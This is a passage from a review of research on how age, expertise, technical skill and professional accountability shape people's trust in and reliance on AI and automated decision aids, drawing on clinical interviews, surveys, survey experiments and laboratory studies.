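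The seniors often did not know how to check an answer until they discovered tools that cited sources or searched the web. They had the domain expertise to be suspicious but lacked the technical skill to check their suspicions. The comparison between juniors and seniors is only suggestive, because Yoon and colleagues do not report how many juniors held each view, and the juniors' workshop was 90 minutes shorter and focused more on trust.

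*Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (2025) is based on interviews with 14 Swedish primary-care professionals and 12 patients who had used an app that asks patients about their symptoms and sends the clinic a report with possible diagnoses and how urgent the case seems. The professionals thought the suggested diagnoses were most useful to inexperienced colleagues, as a reminder of conditions to rule out. They also thought that only long experience and confidence in one's own competence would protect a clinician from trusting the app blindly.

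One of the professionals warned that experience can also be a danger, because a doctor faced with too much information may simply do what he usually does and stop listening to the patient. He could then make mistakes of his own, even if his experience protects him from the app's.

### The worry that juniors will stop learning

Several seafarers in the maritime survey expected an assistant to help young officers by giving them confidence in the safest decision. Others expected it to harm young officers. One wrote that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own".

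A surgeon in Jordan said that an aid's mistakes might be harder to catch than a junior doctor's, because a junior who is wrong often gives it away, for example through a missed examination or an uncertain voice. A wrong answer from AI may sound completely confident, and a junior may not feel able to question it. Seventeen of the 22 Jordanian participants raised the problem of errors that sound confident.

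This worry extends to the long-term loss of skill. If seniors spot mistakes because of their experience, juniors who always follow the aid may never learn to do the same, and nobody will be left to catch the errors when the seniors retire. An intensive-care doctor in Atlanta feared that this decline had already begun, saying that their own skills in examining patients were worse than those of earlier doctors and that younger colleagues' skills were worse still.

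But juniors might also learn faster with an aid than alone if they make their own decision first and then compare it with the aid's explanation. The interviews cannot show which effect is stronger, because the researchers did not measure anyone's skills over time. The fear also partly reflects what experienced people think about others. Most of the Swedish professionals, for example, were experienced, so their account of how beginners use the app is second-hand.

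### Beliefs about older colleagues

Some of the evidence about older professionals comes from other people's opinions of them. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (Rainey, McFadden and Gill, 2026) reports interviews with six clinicians and seven members of the public in Northern Ireland, where hospitals had not yet adopted AI for lung cancer. Members of both groups expected older people to accept AI more slowly. A radiographer predicted that "old-school" colleagues who interpret scans would use it less than younger ones, and a retired nurse thought radiologists with 40 years of experience might refuse to trust it.

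These statements are evidence that a stereotype about older colleagues exists, but not that it is true. None of the six clinicians was a radiologist, so none could speak for the people being described. Another nurse, who thought younger staff would be more accepting, said she did not know what the evidence showed. The retired nurse does not fit the stereotype, since she was keen for hospitals to adopt AI despite having no experience of it.

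Interviews with professionals, like those with older patients, can reveal reasons, such as the designers' reluctance to spend time on checks, but not how common they are. Seventeen of the Jordanian participants (77%) worried about confident errors. This is not an estimate for all Jordanian health workers, because Abu Assab and colleagues chose participants to represent a variety of jobs and career stages and asked everyone about accuracy. Estimating how many Jordanian clinicians share the worry would require a survey of a random sample.

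### Technical skill among professionals

Familiarity with AI is more consistently linked to favourable attitudes than age is. In the survey of 498 physicians, those more familiar with AI had fewer concerns about it. Among the Chinese oncologists, 80% of those with experience in information technology accepted AI, compared with 57% of those without. Three studies in Mertz and colleagues' review found that experience with AI increased trust. As with the public, this may be partly because people who like AI choose to use it.

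Two other studies in the review are exceptions. In one, clinicians' experience with an AI tool that advises on blood use had no significant effect on their trust in it. The other found that people with higher digital literacy had worse attitudes to AI-assisted medical consultations because they distrusted AI more.

Digital skill may do more to make opinions of AI specific than to make them favourable. In Jordan, participants who rated their digital skills highly tended to distinguish between tasks AI does well and those it does badly, while participants with little digital experience more often accepted or rejected AI as a whole. A family doctor who had never seen AI in a clinic could not say whether they trusted it: "I do not know what I would be trusting." Average trust scores could hide such differences, as they did for the students and cadets in Pak and colleagues' experiment.

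For some aids, a user's technical skill also affects the quality of the advice. One of the Swedish patients knew which keywords to type into the triage app and thought this made it easier to use. Another exaggerated symptoms for fear of being sent to a website with sleep advice instead of to a clinician. A doctor who distrusts the app's report may therefore doubt the patient's answers rather than the software. The researchers did not record participants' digital literacy, so they could not test whether less skilled patients gave poorer information.

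### Seriousness of the case

The same person's trust can also vary with the case. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, asked 57 doctors, nurses and other clinicians in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine, whether they would trust AI recommendations for four types of patient.

| Type of patient | Clinicians who would somewhat or strongly trust AI (%) |
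|---|---|
| Stable, on an ordinary ward | 75 |
| Deteriorating, on an ordinary ward | 47 |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44 |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 44 |

At least 18 of the 57 clinicians would have trusted AI with a stable patient but not with a critically ill one. The same clinicians answered all four questions, so differences in age, rank or technical skill cannot explain the 31-point drop in trust. That drop is more than twice the gap between the youngest and oldest groups in the 47-country survey of the public.

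Clinicians who work mainly with very sick patients could seem to distrust AI more than their colleagues do only because they are thinking of different cases. If a hospital gives its hardest cases to its most senior doctors, the difference could look like an effect of age.

A follow-up exercise seemed to show the opposite. Five of the clinicians discussed a patient with septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as giving the first fluids, and more open to it for complex ones, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the two results are compatible. A doctor may see no need for help with an easy decision and welcome it with a hard one, yet trust the advice on the hard one less.

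Darla and colleagues found no significant link between previous use of AI and trust in it for stable patients. However, only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in their clinical work, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio was wide (0.23 to 2.69), so users' odds of trusting AI could have been less than a quarter of non-users' odds or more than twice as high. All the answers also concerned imagined patients, so they do not show whether experts actually follow advice less.

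### Professional role and accountability

Clinicians also consider who will be blamed. A psychiatrist in Jordan expected to be liable if a patient came to harm after the psychiatrist followed an AI's advice, and did not know whether the hospital or the software company would share responsibility. A cardiologist said that if a doctor overruled the AI and the patient did badly, people would ask why the doctor had ignored it.

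Accountability can therefore increase or decrease clinicians' reliance on an aid, whatever they think of it. Doctors may reject good advice because they fear blame for following bad advice, or accept bad advice because they fear blame for overruling the aid. Many of the Jordanian participants said that without clear legal rules they would keep to conventional practice regardless of what AI recommended. A hospital that mistook this for distrust of the software might try to improve the software when it needed a clearer liability policy.

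An intensive-care nurse said it would be hard to challenge a doctor's order that was based on AI, because "Nurses carry risk but not authority." If she carried out the order, an observer might count this as reliance on the AI even if she thought the advice was wrong. A cancer nurse said she could not evaluate an algorithm herself but would trust one that the hospital had verified. Similarly, several of the Swedish patients saw no need to question the triage app because they trusted the health service that used it.

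Pharmacists may trust AI more than doctors and nurses do. *AI in Health Care Service Quality* (2025), a systematic review, describes a study that found this, and suggests the reason is that pharmacists are more used to technology for managing medicines. They may also have different tasks in mind. A pharmacist in Jordan welcomed AI that warns of interactions between drugs, but would never let it decide whether to stop a drug, replace it or accept the risk. If pharmacists think of warnings while doctors think of treatment decisions, they could report different levels of trust even if they agree on how far to trust AI with each task.

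### Separating age, expertise, skill and responsibility

Domain expertise, age and responsibility usually rise together at work. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (2026), a nationwide survey of about 2,700 physicians, rank correlated with age (0.68) and years of practice (0.66).

| Rank | Median age | Median years of practice |
|---|---|---|
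| Chief physician | 51 | 27 |
| Associate chief physician | 44 | 18 |
| Attending physician | 36 | 10 |

If chief physicians trusted an aid less than attending physicians did, the cause could be their age, their greater medical knowledge or their responsibility for other people's decisions. Technical skill complicates the comparison further, because it rises with seniority in some workplaces and falls in others. Senior staff may have used an aid for years, or they may leave the software to their juniors.

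The effects could also cancel out. For example, expertise might raise senior doctors' trust by half a point by helping them see where an aid is useful, while responsibility for the outcome might lower it by the same amount by making them more cautious. A survey would then find no difference between senior and junior doctors, even though seniority affects trust in two ways.

Statistical controls can help only if the sample includes enough people who break the usual pattern, such as nurses who qualified at 45 and young doctors who run small clinics alone. In the survey of 498 physicians, chief physicians were less sceptical of AI than juniors, although scepticism had no notable link with age or years of practice. This hints that something about a chief's position, such as the freedom to overrule an aid, matters more than age. It also contradicts the idea that senior doctors are the main opponents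 of AI. But the difference was fairly small, and the survey compared many groups, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Heavin, Phillips-Wren and Jefferson (2026), in *An exploratory study of factors influencing the use of Generative AI*, describe their sample as 215 professionals, but it included undergraduates, and 60% of respondents were aged 18 to 24. Only 44% used language models for work. With so few experienced people, the sample provides little evidence about how expertise affects trust.

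Heavin and colleagues found that trust was strongly linked to whether respondents thought it was a good idea to use ChatGPT or a similar model to support their decisions. Trust alone explained 37% of the variation in their answers. Adding the model's usefulness explained about 8 percentage points more. Adding whether its use conflicted with the respondent's values then explained only about 2 more, although the researchers call values a "missing link". These results concern respondents' opinions about using the model, not whether they followed its advice.

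## Survey experiments that vary the aid or the advice

Two doctors who report different levels of trust in AI may be picturing different programs and patients. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity with a survey experiment, in which they describe an aid or a case and randomly vary parts of the description. Such experiments show how each change affects people's answers, but they are less informative about age and skill, which researchers cannot assign at random.

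### What randomisation can and cannot show

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* varied eight features of a story about a visit to the doctor. For example, some respondents read that they might have leukaemia, and others that they might have sleep apnoea. The study assigned these versions at random, so the two groups had similar ages, skills and attitudes on average, and any large difference in their trust in the AI would almost certainly be due to the disease. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* used a similar method with 3,000 US adults to estimate how each feature of a hypothetical visit affected whether they would choose it and how much they would trust the diagnosis.

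Suppose that describing an aid as thoroughly tested raises trust by 0.6 points among programmers and by 0.2 points among everyone else. If researchers assigned the description at random, they can conclude that it caused both increases. But programmers may respond more for reasons other than their programming skill, since they also tend to be younger and better paid than other people. Bansak (2017) shows in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* that the usual comparisons between groups do not reliably reveal how an effect would change if researchers changed the trait itself. To estimate that, researchers have to adjust for the other differences between the groups, and they can adjust only for those they have measured.

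Researchers cannot change a respondent's age, but they can slightly change what respondents know. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, randomly varied whether 1,491 Americans read news about AI. This is the closest a survey comes to assigning knowledge, although reading a news item is a much smaller change than working with computers for years.

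Respondents also have to imagine whatever a story leaves out. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes two experiments using stories that left out whether the AI agreed with the doctor, although agreement affects patients' trust. If older people tended to imagine agreement and younger people disagreement, the two groups would in effect be rating different consultations.

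### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave respondents a task in order to measure reliance as well as trust. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented adults in cities.

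Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. In five untimed practice rounds, they learned after each answer whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the aircraft's distinguishing features were partly or completely hidden. After most answers, they received advice and could change their minds.

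The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice:

- whether it came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether the advice was right or wrong

Together these made eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, respondents received no advice and kept their first answer.

Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this figure understates how often they followed advice that contradicted them. The advice was right about half the time and there were only two possible answers, so it should have contradicted respondents in about half of the rounds. If they changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in about 46% of those rounds.

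The main measure, the share of answers that respondents changed, is similar to the switch fraction. It counts good and bad changes alike, so it does not show whether people relied on the advice too much or too little.

### A curved relation between AI background and switching

Horowitz and Kahn combined three measures into an index of "AI background" that runs from 0 to 1. Familiarity, or whether respondents had heard about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere, makes up two fifths of the index. Experience, which covers programming and using an application they recognized as AI, makes up another two fifths. Knowledge makes up only one fifth because the two quiz questions were so hard that just 25 people got both completely right. A high score therefore reflects contact with AI more than tested understanding of it.

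They expected switching to rise and then fall as background increased, because people with a little background would feel informed without seeing AI's limits. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate how much they have.

The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was about 20% for people with the least background, rose to about 25% as background increased, and then fell to about 16%. Each of the three parts of the index gave a similar curve.

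| | Lowest score (%) | Peak (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Knowledge | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Experience | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Whole index | 20 | 25 | 16 |

A straight-line correlation could miss such a curve. According to the published coefficients, the whole-index curve peaks at a score of about 0.42 and returns to its starting height at about 0.83. In a sample spread evenly between 0 and 0.83, the rise and fall would cancel out, so the best straight line would be flat and a researcher would conclude that background makes no difference. The researcher would find that people with more background switch more if the survey covered only beginners, and that they switch less if it covered only programmers.

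Curves like this could explain some of the conflict between earlier surveys, but probably not all of it. Tully and colleagues found that people who scored higher on tests of AI knowledge were less receptive to AI, and such tests have little weight in this index.

The fall at the top is also less certain than the rise. The 16% figure is for an index score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, for which the same coefficients give about 19%. About three quarters of respondents scored below 0.32, so the right-hand side of the curve depends on relatively few people. The position of the peak is also uncertain, because the unadjusted averages peak near 0.2, about half the score at which the fitted curve peaks. Horowitz and Kahn fitted a curve that has to be symmetrical, so a steep rise among the many people with low scores can affect where it bends among the few with high scores.

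It is harder to say whether the curve shows aversion at one end and automation bias in the middle, because Horowitz and Kahn fitted it only to rounds with AI advice. People with little AI background might be just as reluctant to change their answers for a human analyst, which would make them averse to advice in general and not to algorithms. Respondents overall showed no consistent preference for humans. They changed their answers most often for a fully trained human analyst, but more often for an AI still in training than for a human still in training.

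The people in the middle may not have been biased either. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can hardly do a task has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested aid. The advice in this experiment was worthless on average, but respondents could not have known that. With a real aid that was right 90% of the time, the group that switched most would probably have made the fewest mistakes.

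Horowitz and Kahn also report a result on the quality of reliance. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, they looked at the changes that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. About half of these changes were corrections among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This fits the theory that knowledge improves calibration, but it is unclear how knowing about AI would help someone recognize an aircraft. People with more AI background may also have paid closer attention to the pictures.

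### Self-confidence reduced switching

Respondents who did well in practice were less willing to change their answers on an AI's recommendation. Those who got none of the five practice rounds right switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% among those who got all five right. The most successful group also distinguished more between aids, switching 20% of the time for the tested AI and 16% for the one still in training. Respondents followed the fully trained human analyst about 24% of the time, regardless of their practice scores.

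Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, because respondents saw how well they were doing. It could also measure skill, and skilled people have less reason to switch. But most of the differences in practice scores were probably due to luck. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.21, close to the √(5 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.12 expected if everyone had guessed. The feedback therefore came close to assigning self-confidence at random, which makes it more likely that confidence itself reduced switching.

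*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) supports this with a direct measure of confidence. Its participants received an AI's recommendations for a task in which they estimated the probability that people in photographs were over 21. Participants who were 50 points more confident in their own estimates, on a 0-to-100 scale, gave the AI about 0.14 less weight, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting its estimate. Those who thought the AI was 50 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.17 more weight. These results fit the theory that people weigh trust in an aid against confidence in themselves.

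Age had little effect in either experiment. In the photograph experiment, the older half of participants gave the AI 0.03 less weight than the younger half, which was not a significant difference. In the aircraft experiment, where respondents were aged 18 to 93, an age difference of 50 years changed the chance of switching after AI advice by less than 2.5 percentage points, much less than the gap between people with the best and worst practice scores. The aircraft result is good evidence that older people do not generally reject automated advice, at least on an unfamiliar task where they have no more expertise than younger people.

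Responses to information about the aid did vary with people's trust in AI. Whether the algorithm had finished its testing made little difference to respondents with below-average trust, but those with above-average trust were substantially more likely to switch if it had. Because trust was not randomly assigned, this does not show that making people more trusting would make them pay more attention to test results.

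### Four generations and a simulated chatbot

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,485 US adults from four generations. They were drawn from the 2,165 people sampled for an earlier study, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024).

Each participant sent 20 ready-made questions to what looked like a chatbot but was a simulation with prepared answers, all of them accurate. The questions were about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. One was whether it was safe to take the medicine Topamax with Tylenol. Participants rated the accuracy and risk of each answer and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end they rated how trustworthy the system was.

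The researchers randomly varied how human the system seemed. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The voice made people of all ages rate the answers as slightly more accurate, but the wording made no difference.

The generations differed more. The table gives each generation's odds of choosing a higher rating, where 1 is the average across the four generations.

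| Generation | Age | Trustworthiness of the system | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 18–26 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Millennials | 27–42 | No clear difference from average | 1.38 |
| Generation X | 43–57 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Baby boomers | 58–77 | No clear difference from average | 0.80 |

Gen Z gave the lowest ratings on both measures. Baby boomers rated accuracy almost as low, and the two middle generations rated it highest. As with AI background, the relationship between age and accuracy ratings was not linear. A model that treated the generations separately fitted these ratings better than one that assumed a steady rise or fall with age.

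The generations also differed in other ways. Half of the Gen Z participants were Hispanic, for instance, compared with about 5% of the baby boomers. The pattern remained when Cohn and colleagues adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

Every answer in the experiment was accurate, so the lower ratings from Gen Z and baby boomers reflected worse judgement of these answers. They do not show that either generation is poorly calibrated in general, because a person who doubts everything would do badly here but well in an experiment with many wrong answers. The experiment also cannot show whether the middle generations recognized good answers or simply believed whatever they read.

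Older participants were more likely than younger ones to say they would check answers about health and medication, but less likely to say this about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues point out that older people are more likely to be ill and to take several medicines, so a mistake could do them more harm. Whether older people appear more or less careful than younger ones would therefore depend on the topics a survey covers.

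### Whether experience explains the difference from polls

Gen Z's low ratings fit Pew's finding that young Americans are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. But the ratings conflict with polls about advice, such as Gallup's, in which younger people have more confidence in AI than baby boomers do.

One possible explanation is that all the participants had used voice technology. Older people who avoid such technology may also be the ones who trust AI least. Leaving them out would raise the average trust of the older participants but have less effect on the younger group, because few young people avoid the technology.

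Gallup's poll gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. It found that 15% of baby boomers and 32% of Gen Z adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise about money. If half of baby boomers had used voice technology, and that half included all the boomers with confidence in AI, then 30% of boomers with this experience would have some confidence in AI, almost the same as in Gen Z. So even under an assumption chosen to make the effect large, excluding inexperienced people would nearly close the gap but not reverse it. The gap could reverse if far fewer than half of boomers had used voice technology, but that is unlikely because 55% of people aged 50 and over in the University of Michigan's poll had used AI that they speak or type to.

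Other surveys also suggest that experience with AI does not fully explain age differences. In KFF's poll, the age gap in confidence about judging a chatbot's answers was smaller among AI users, but younger users were still more confident. In the Polish survey *Generative AI use before medical visits*, the correlation between age and trust was −0.758 among people who had used AI for health questions and −0.762 in the full sample. The Polish comparison is a weak test because 84% of the full sample were users, so the two figures describe mostly the same people.

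Experience with voice technology could help explain why Cohn and colleagues did not find the usual distrust among older people, but not why Gen Z was less trusting than the middle generations. They suggest that young people have used modern AI more and are more aware that it makes things up. They could not test this because they did not measure participants' wider experience with technology.

The difference could also come from what people rated or when they rated it. Cohn's participants judged a particular system after reading 20 of its answers, while Gallup asked about AI in general. Cohn and colleagues had collected their data by May 2024, almost two years before Gallup's survey, and chatbot use rose quickly in between.

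### Comparing trust in AI with trust in people

Someone who distrusts an AI's diagnosis may distrust diagnoses in general. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, could separate the two kinds of distrust because they randomly divided about 2,100 Hungarians into two groups. Both groups read about decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport (buying a car) and financial investment. One group read that people made the decisions, and the other that an AI-based automated system supported them.

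Respondents trusted the human decisions more in every field except investment. Across the four fields, AI involvement lowered average trust from 5.1 to 4.6.

The next table shows how much more the oldest respondents, aged 60 to 69, trusted each kind of decision than those aged 18 to 29. It also compares college graduates with those with at most a primary education. The figures are adjusted for other characteristics, including income, privacy concerns and understanding of AI.

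| Decision | Oldest minus youngest: human | Oldest minus youngest: AI | College minus primary: human | College minus primary: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | +0.94 | +0.88 | +0.38 | +0.43 |
| Hiring | +0.35 | +0.21 | +0.38 | +0.31 |
| Buying a car | +0.24 | +0.45 | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Investment | −0.42 | +0.21 | +0.34 | +0.19 |

Older Hungarians trusted medical AI 0.88 points more than young adults did, but they also trusted human diagnoses 0.94 points more. They had greater trust in medical decisions of either kind, and AI involvement reduced their trust about as much as it reduced young adults' trust. Asking only about AI would have made older Hungarians seem especially keen on medical AI.

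AI support seems to have affected the age groups' trust differently only in the field of investment. Older respondents trusted human investment decisions less than young adults did, but they trusted AI-supported ones at least as much. The two age gaps differ by 0.63 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5. Because there were four fields to compare, one difference of this size could still be due to chance.

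Education followed a similar pattern to age in medicine. Graduates generally trusted both human and AI-supported decisions more, so their higher trust was not specific to AI. By contrast, people who understood AI well trusted human diagnoses 0.21 points more than other people did, but AI-supported diagnoses 0.48 points more. For investment, they trusted human decisions slightly less and AI-supported ones 0.36 points more. People who worried about privacy and people with less open personalities had a stronger preference for human decisions.

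These results seem to contradict GKI's *Trust may be the key to the spread of artificial intelligence*, a July 2025 poll of 1,000 Hungarians in which trust in AI fell with age and was higher among frequent users. The experiment compared older and younger people with the same understanding of AI, but the poll did not adjust for understanding. If older Hungarians understand AI less well on average, both results could be right. The experiment also included nobody over 69, and its questions were about specific decisions, while GKI asked how reliable people find AI.

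### Differences between fields

The age gap also varied by field in the experiment by Pak and colleagues, in which students, military cadets and older adults rated stories about everyday automation. Across all the stories, older adults' trust averaged 5.0 out of 7 and students' 4.6, a modest gap that came entirely from two of the four fields.

| Field | Students | Older adults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
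| Transport | 5.0 | 6.3 | +1.3 |
| Consumer electronics | 5.1 | 5.8 | +0.7 |
| Banking | 4.1 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Health | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

Older people trusted automation in cars much more than students did, but the two groups showed no clear difference in their trust in automated medical devices. Drawing conclusions about older people's trust in decision aids from a single field, as most studies do, is therefore risky.

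Pak and colleagues suggest that older people value automation that helps them stay independent. Someone who worries about having to give up driving may welcome automatic brakes even if they sometimes fail. The same motive could explain why older adults trusted banking systems that act for the customer, such as automatic bill payment, more than those that only provide information. But older adults trusted health automation least, even though it can also help people live independently. The researchers suggest this is because older people use medical devices more and so know more about their faults.

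They did not measure motive or experience. Each field had only four stories, each about a different device, so the high rating for transport may reflect the particular devices, which included satellite navigation and blind-spot alerts. When Rovira and colleagues asked about self-driving cars instead, older and younger adults had similar average trust.

The cadets' ratings depended more on what the automation did than on the field it was used in. They gave 5.8 to systems that provide information and 3.5 to systems that make decisions or act on them, while students rated the two kinds about equally. Cadets and students were almost the same age, so neither age nor generation can explain the contrast. Military training might explain it, but the cadets had chosen a military career and may have differed from the students before training.

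## Laboratory studies of younger and older users

In a laboratory, researchers can give younger and older adults the same aid, control when it fails, and record both trust and reliance. Opinion polls and stories can show how much older people say they trust an aid, but not what they do when it is wrong. If declining working memory makes errors harder to catch, older adults should follow more wrong advice and lower their trust less after a failure. Some experiments have found this, but in others older adults relied on the aid as much as younger adults did, or checked it more. Across these experiments, older adults seldom reported less trust than younger adults.

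### Wrong doses and missed medicines

Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) found the clearest over-reliance among older adults. Their participants managed a simulated course of medicines while a computer told them what to take, when and how much. Sometimes it recommended the wrong dose or gave no reminder when a medicine was due. Ho, Kiff and colleagues report in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* that older participants trusted the system more than younger ones did, and so were more likely to take a wrong dose it recommended or miss a medicine when it did not remind them.

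Both mistakes count as over-reliance, because a missing reminder implies that nothing is due. They were most common with a highly reliable system, but older participants also made them often when the system was right only 67.5% of the time. Older participants checked the system more than younger ones did and still followed more of its errors, so inattention does not explain their mistakes.

Older users relied too much even on a poor aid. Ho and colleagues think this may put them at greater risk than a nearly perfect aid, which many researchers worry people will stop checking. A person who followed every instruction would make one mistake in 100 with an aid that was right 99% of the time, but 32 or 33 with one that was right 67.5% of the time.

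### Checking alarms in a simulated farm vehicle

*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) reports an experiment in which 60 adults aged 65 to 75 were more cautious than 60 students aged 18 to 24. Each participant operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They had to avoid deer and use the arrow keys to keep a drifting square in the middle of a box. They could see the view ahead only while holding down the space bar, and they could not control the square while they looked.

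An automated alarm warned participants of deer. It was right in 229 of the hour's 240 fifteen-second periods (95.4%). For half the participants, ten of the eleven errors were false alarms. For the other half, ten were misses, in which a deer appeared without a warning.

Participants gradually adapted to the kind of error the alarm made. Those who had mostly false alarms kept checking the view when the alarm went off, but looked less when it was silent. Those who had mostly misses kept looking when it was silent and came to accept the alarms. Older adults adapted in the same way, but more slowly.

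Older adults also checked the view more often than students during alarms, but both groups checked about equally often when the alarm was silent. Checking during alarms made good sense for participants whose aid's errors were mostly false alarms, because 10 of their 60 alarms were false. It was much less useful for those whose aid's errors were mostly misses, because only one of their 51 alarms was false.

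Yet older adults reported more trust in the system than students did. Sanchez suggests that older adults valued its help more because they found it harder to do two tasks at once. Despite the older adults' extra checking, the students hit fewer deer and controlled the square better. A survey of trust alone would have made older adults look more reliant on the system than students, although their more frequent checks suggest they relied on it less.

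Experience with farm vehicles had a similar effect. Sanchez gave the same task to 20 men aged 19 to 29 who had driven tractors and harvesters, and compared them with the 20 students whose alarm had made its errors at the same times. The farmers relied less on the alarms, but their trust was no lower. Sanchez suggests that farmers may take a single error as a sign that a machine is broken. However, the groups differed in more than farming experience, since the farmers were all men from Iowa and Illinois and the students were men and women at a university in Atlanta.

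### Equal reliance on a diabetes aid

*Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012) found no clear age difference in reliance on a decision aid. The study asked 45 students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83 to imagine they had just learned they had diabetes. Participants answered 30 multiple-choice questions about managing it, using information on the screen. A third had no aid. The others had a simulated smartphone app that recommended an answer and was right on 20 of the 30 questions, with its first mistake on the eighth. The app showed half of these participants a picture of gears and the other half a picture of a smiling young female doctor.

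Participants could accept the recommendation, reject it, or first look at the other possible answers, which took 30 seconds. The researchers scored each decision 1 for rejecting at once, 2 for rejecting after looking at the other answers, 3 for accepting after looking at them, and 4 for accepting at once.

| | Trust (1–7) | Reliance score (1–4) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, gears | 4.46 | 2.98 | 62 |
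| Students, doctor | 5.40 | 3.29 | 65 |
| Older adults, gears | 5.20 | 3.09 | 63 |
| Older adults, doctor | 5.12 | 3.34 | 66 |

The doctor's picture raised reliance on the app in both age groups, but it raised reported trust only among students. One possible reason is that the doctor looked about 25, and older adults may respond differently to a much younger adviser. A follow-up by Pak et al. found that the apparent age and gender of a human-like aid can affect trust.

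Both groups did better with the app than without it, when students got 49% of the answers right and older adults 54%. Accepting every recommendation would have given 67% correct answers, slightly more than any group achieved, so on average neither age group could tell good advice from bad well enough to do better than the app alone. The reliance score counts good and bad advice together, so it does not show whether one age group accepted more of the app's mistakes.

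The experiment also offers some support for the idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence. Participants accepted 80% of recommendations when their trust in the app was at least as high as their confidence in their answer, and 34% when it was lower. But they gave both ratings after making their choice. Someone who has just rejected a recommendation is likely to report little trust, so the ratings may partly reflect the decision.

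Older adults may even use an aid too little. McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, had 45 younger and 45 older adults search X-ray images of luggage. Some had an aid that detected 90% of the threats but also flagged 25% of the harmless bags. The aid made younger adults better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones but did not help older adults, which suggests that the older adults underused its advice. Yet both age groups judged the aid equally reliable.

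### Average trust and the response to failure

Older adults could report more trust either because they trust an aid more from the start or because they lower their trust less when it fails. Suppose a failure lowers trust from 5 to 3 among younger adults and from 5 to 4.6 among older adults. If half of the ratings follow a failure, the averages will be 4 and 4.8, even though both groups started with the same level of trust.

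An experiment by Sanchez, Fisk and Rogers (2004) suggests that older adults can be more responsive to an aid's failures than younger adults. Participants counted objects in a video of a road while monitoring a set of gauges with an aid that was right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. Sanchez and colleagues report that older adults trusted the 60% aid less than the 80% one, while younger adults trusted the two about equally. Older adults also did worse on the counting task with the 60% aid. They may have noticed its errors more because the errors created extra work that was harder for them to manage.

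Sanchez's farm-vehicle experiment had similar results. The alarm's errors came in the first half of the hour for some participants, in the second half for others, and throughout the hour for the rest. Older adults reported more trust than students except when the errors came in the second half, shortly before the questionnaire. Late errors also lowered older adults' estimates of the alarm's reliability, but not students' estimates.

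Three other experiments suggest that older adults respond less to failure, although the evidence from each is limited. In the medication experiment, older adults lowered their trust less when the system made mistakes. Rovira and colleagues found a similar result when they gave 86 younger and 52 older adults stories about self-driving cars. In one story, the car drove through a road closure and hit some cones. The two groups' trust hardly differed after a success. Older adults' trust was higher after a failure, but this gap was not quite significant on its own (*p* = 0.057). Their trust did fall significantly less than younger adults' (*p* = 0.027). The study did not test reliance, because participants had no actual car to use.

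The third experiment concerned signals that a self-driving car might show to pedestrians. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, showed videos of a car approaching across a car park to 19 adults aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would let the pedestrian cross. Participants filled in the Jian questionnaire after an introduction to the signals, again after 18 videos with correct signals, and finally after 18 more in which six signals did not match the car's movements.

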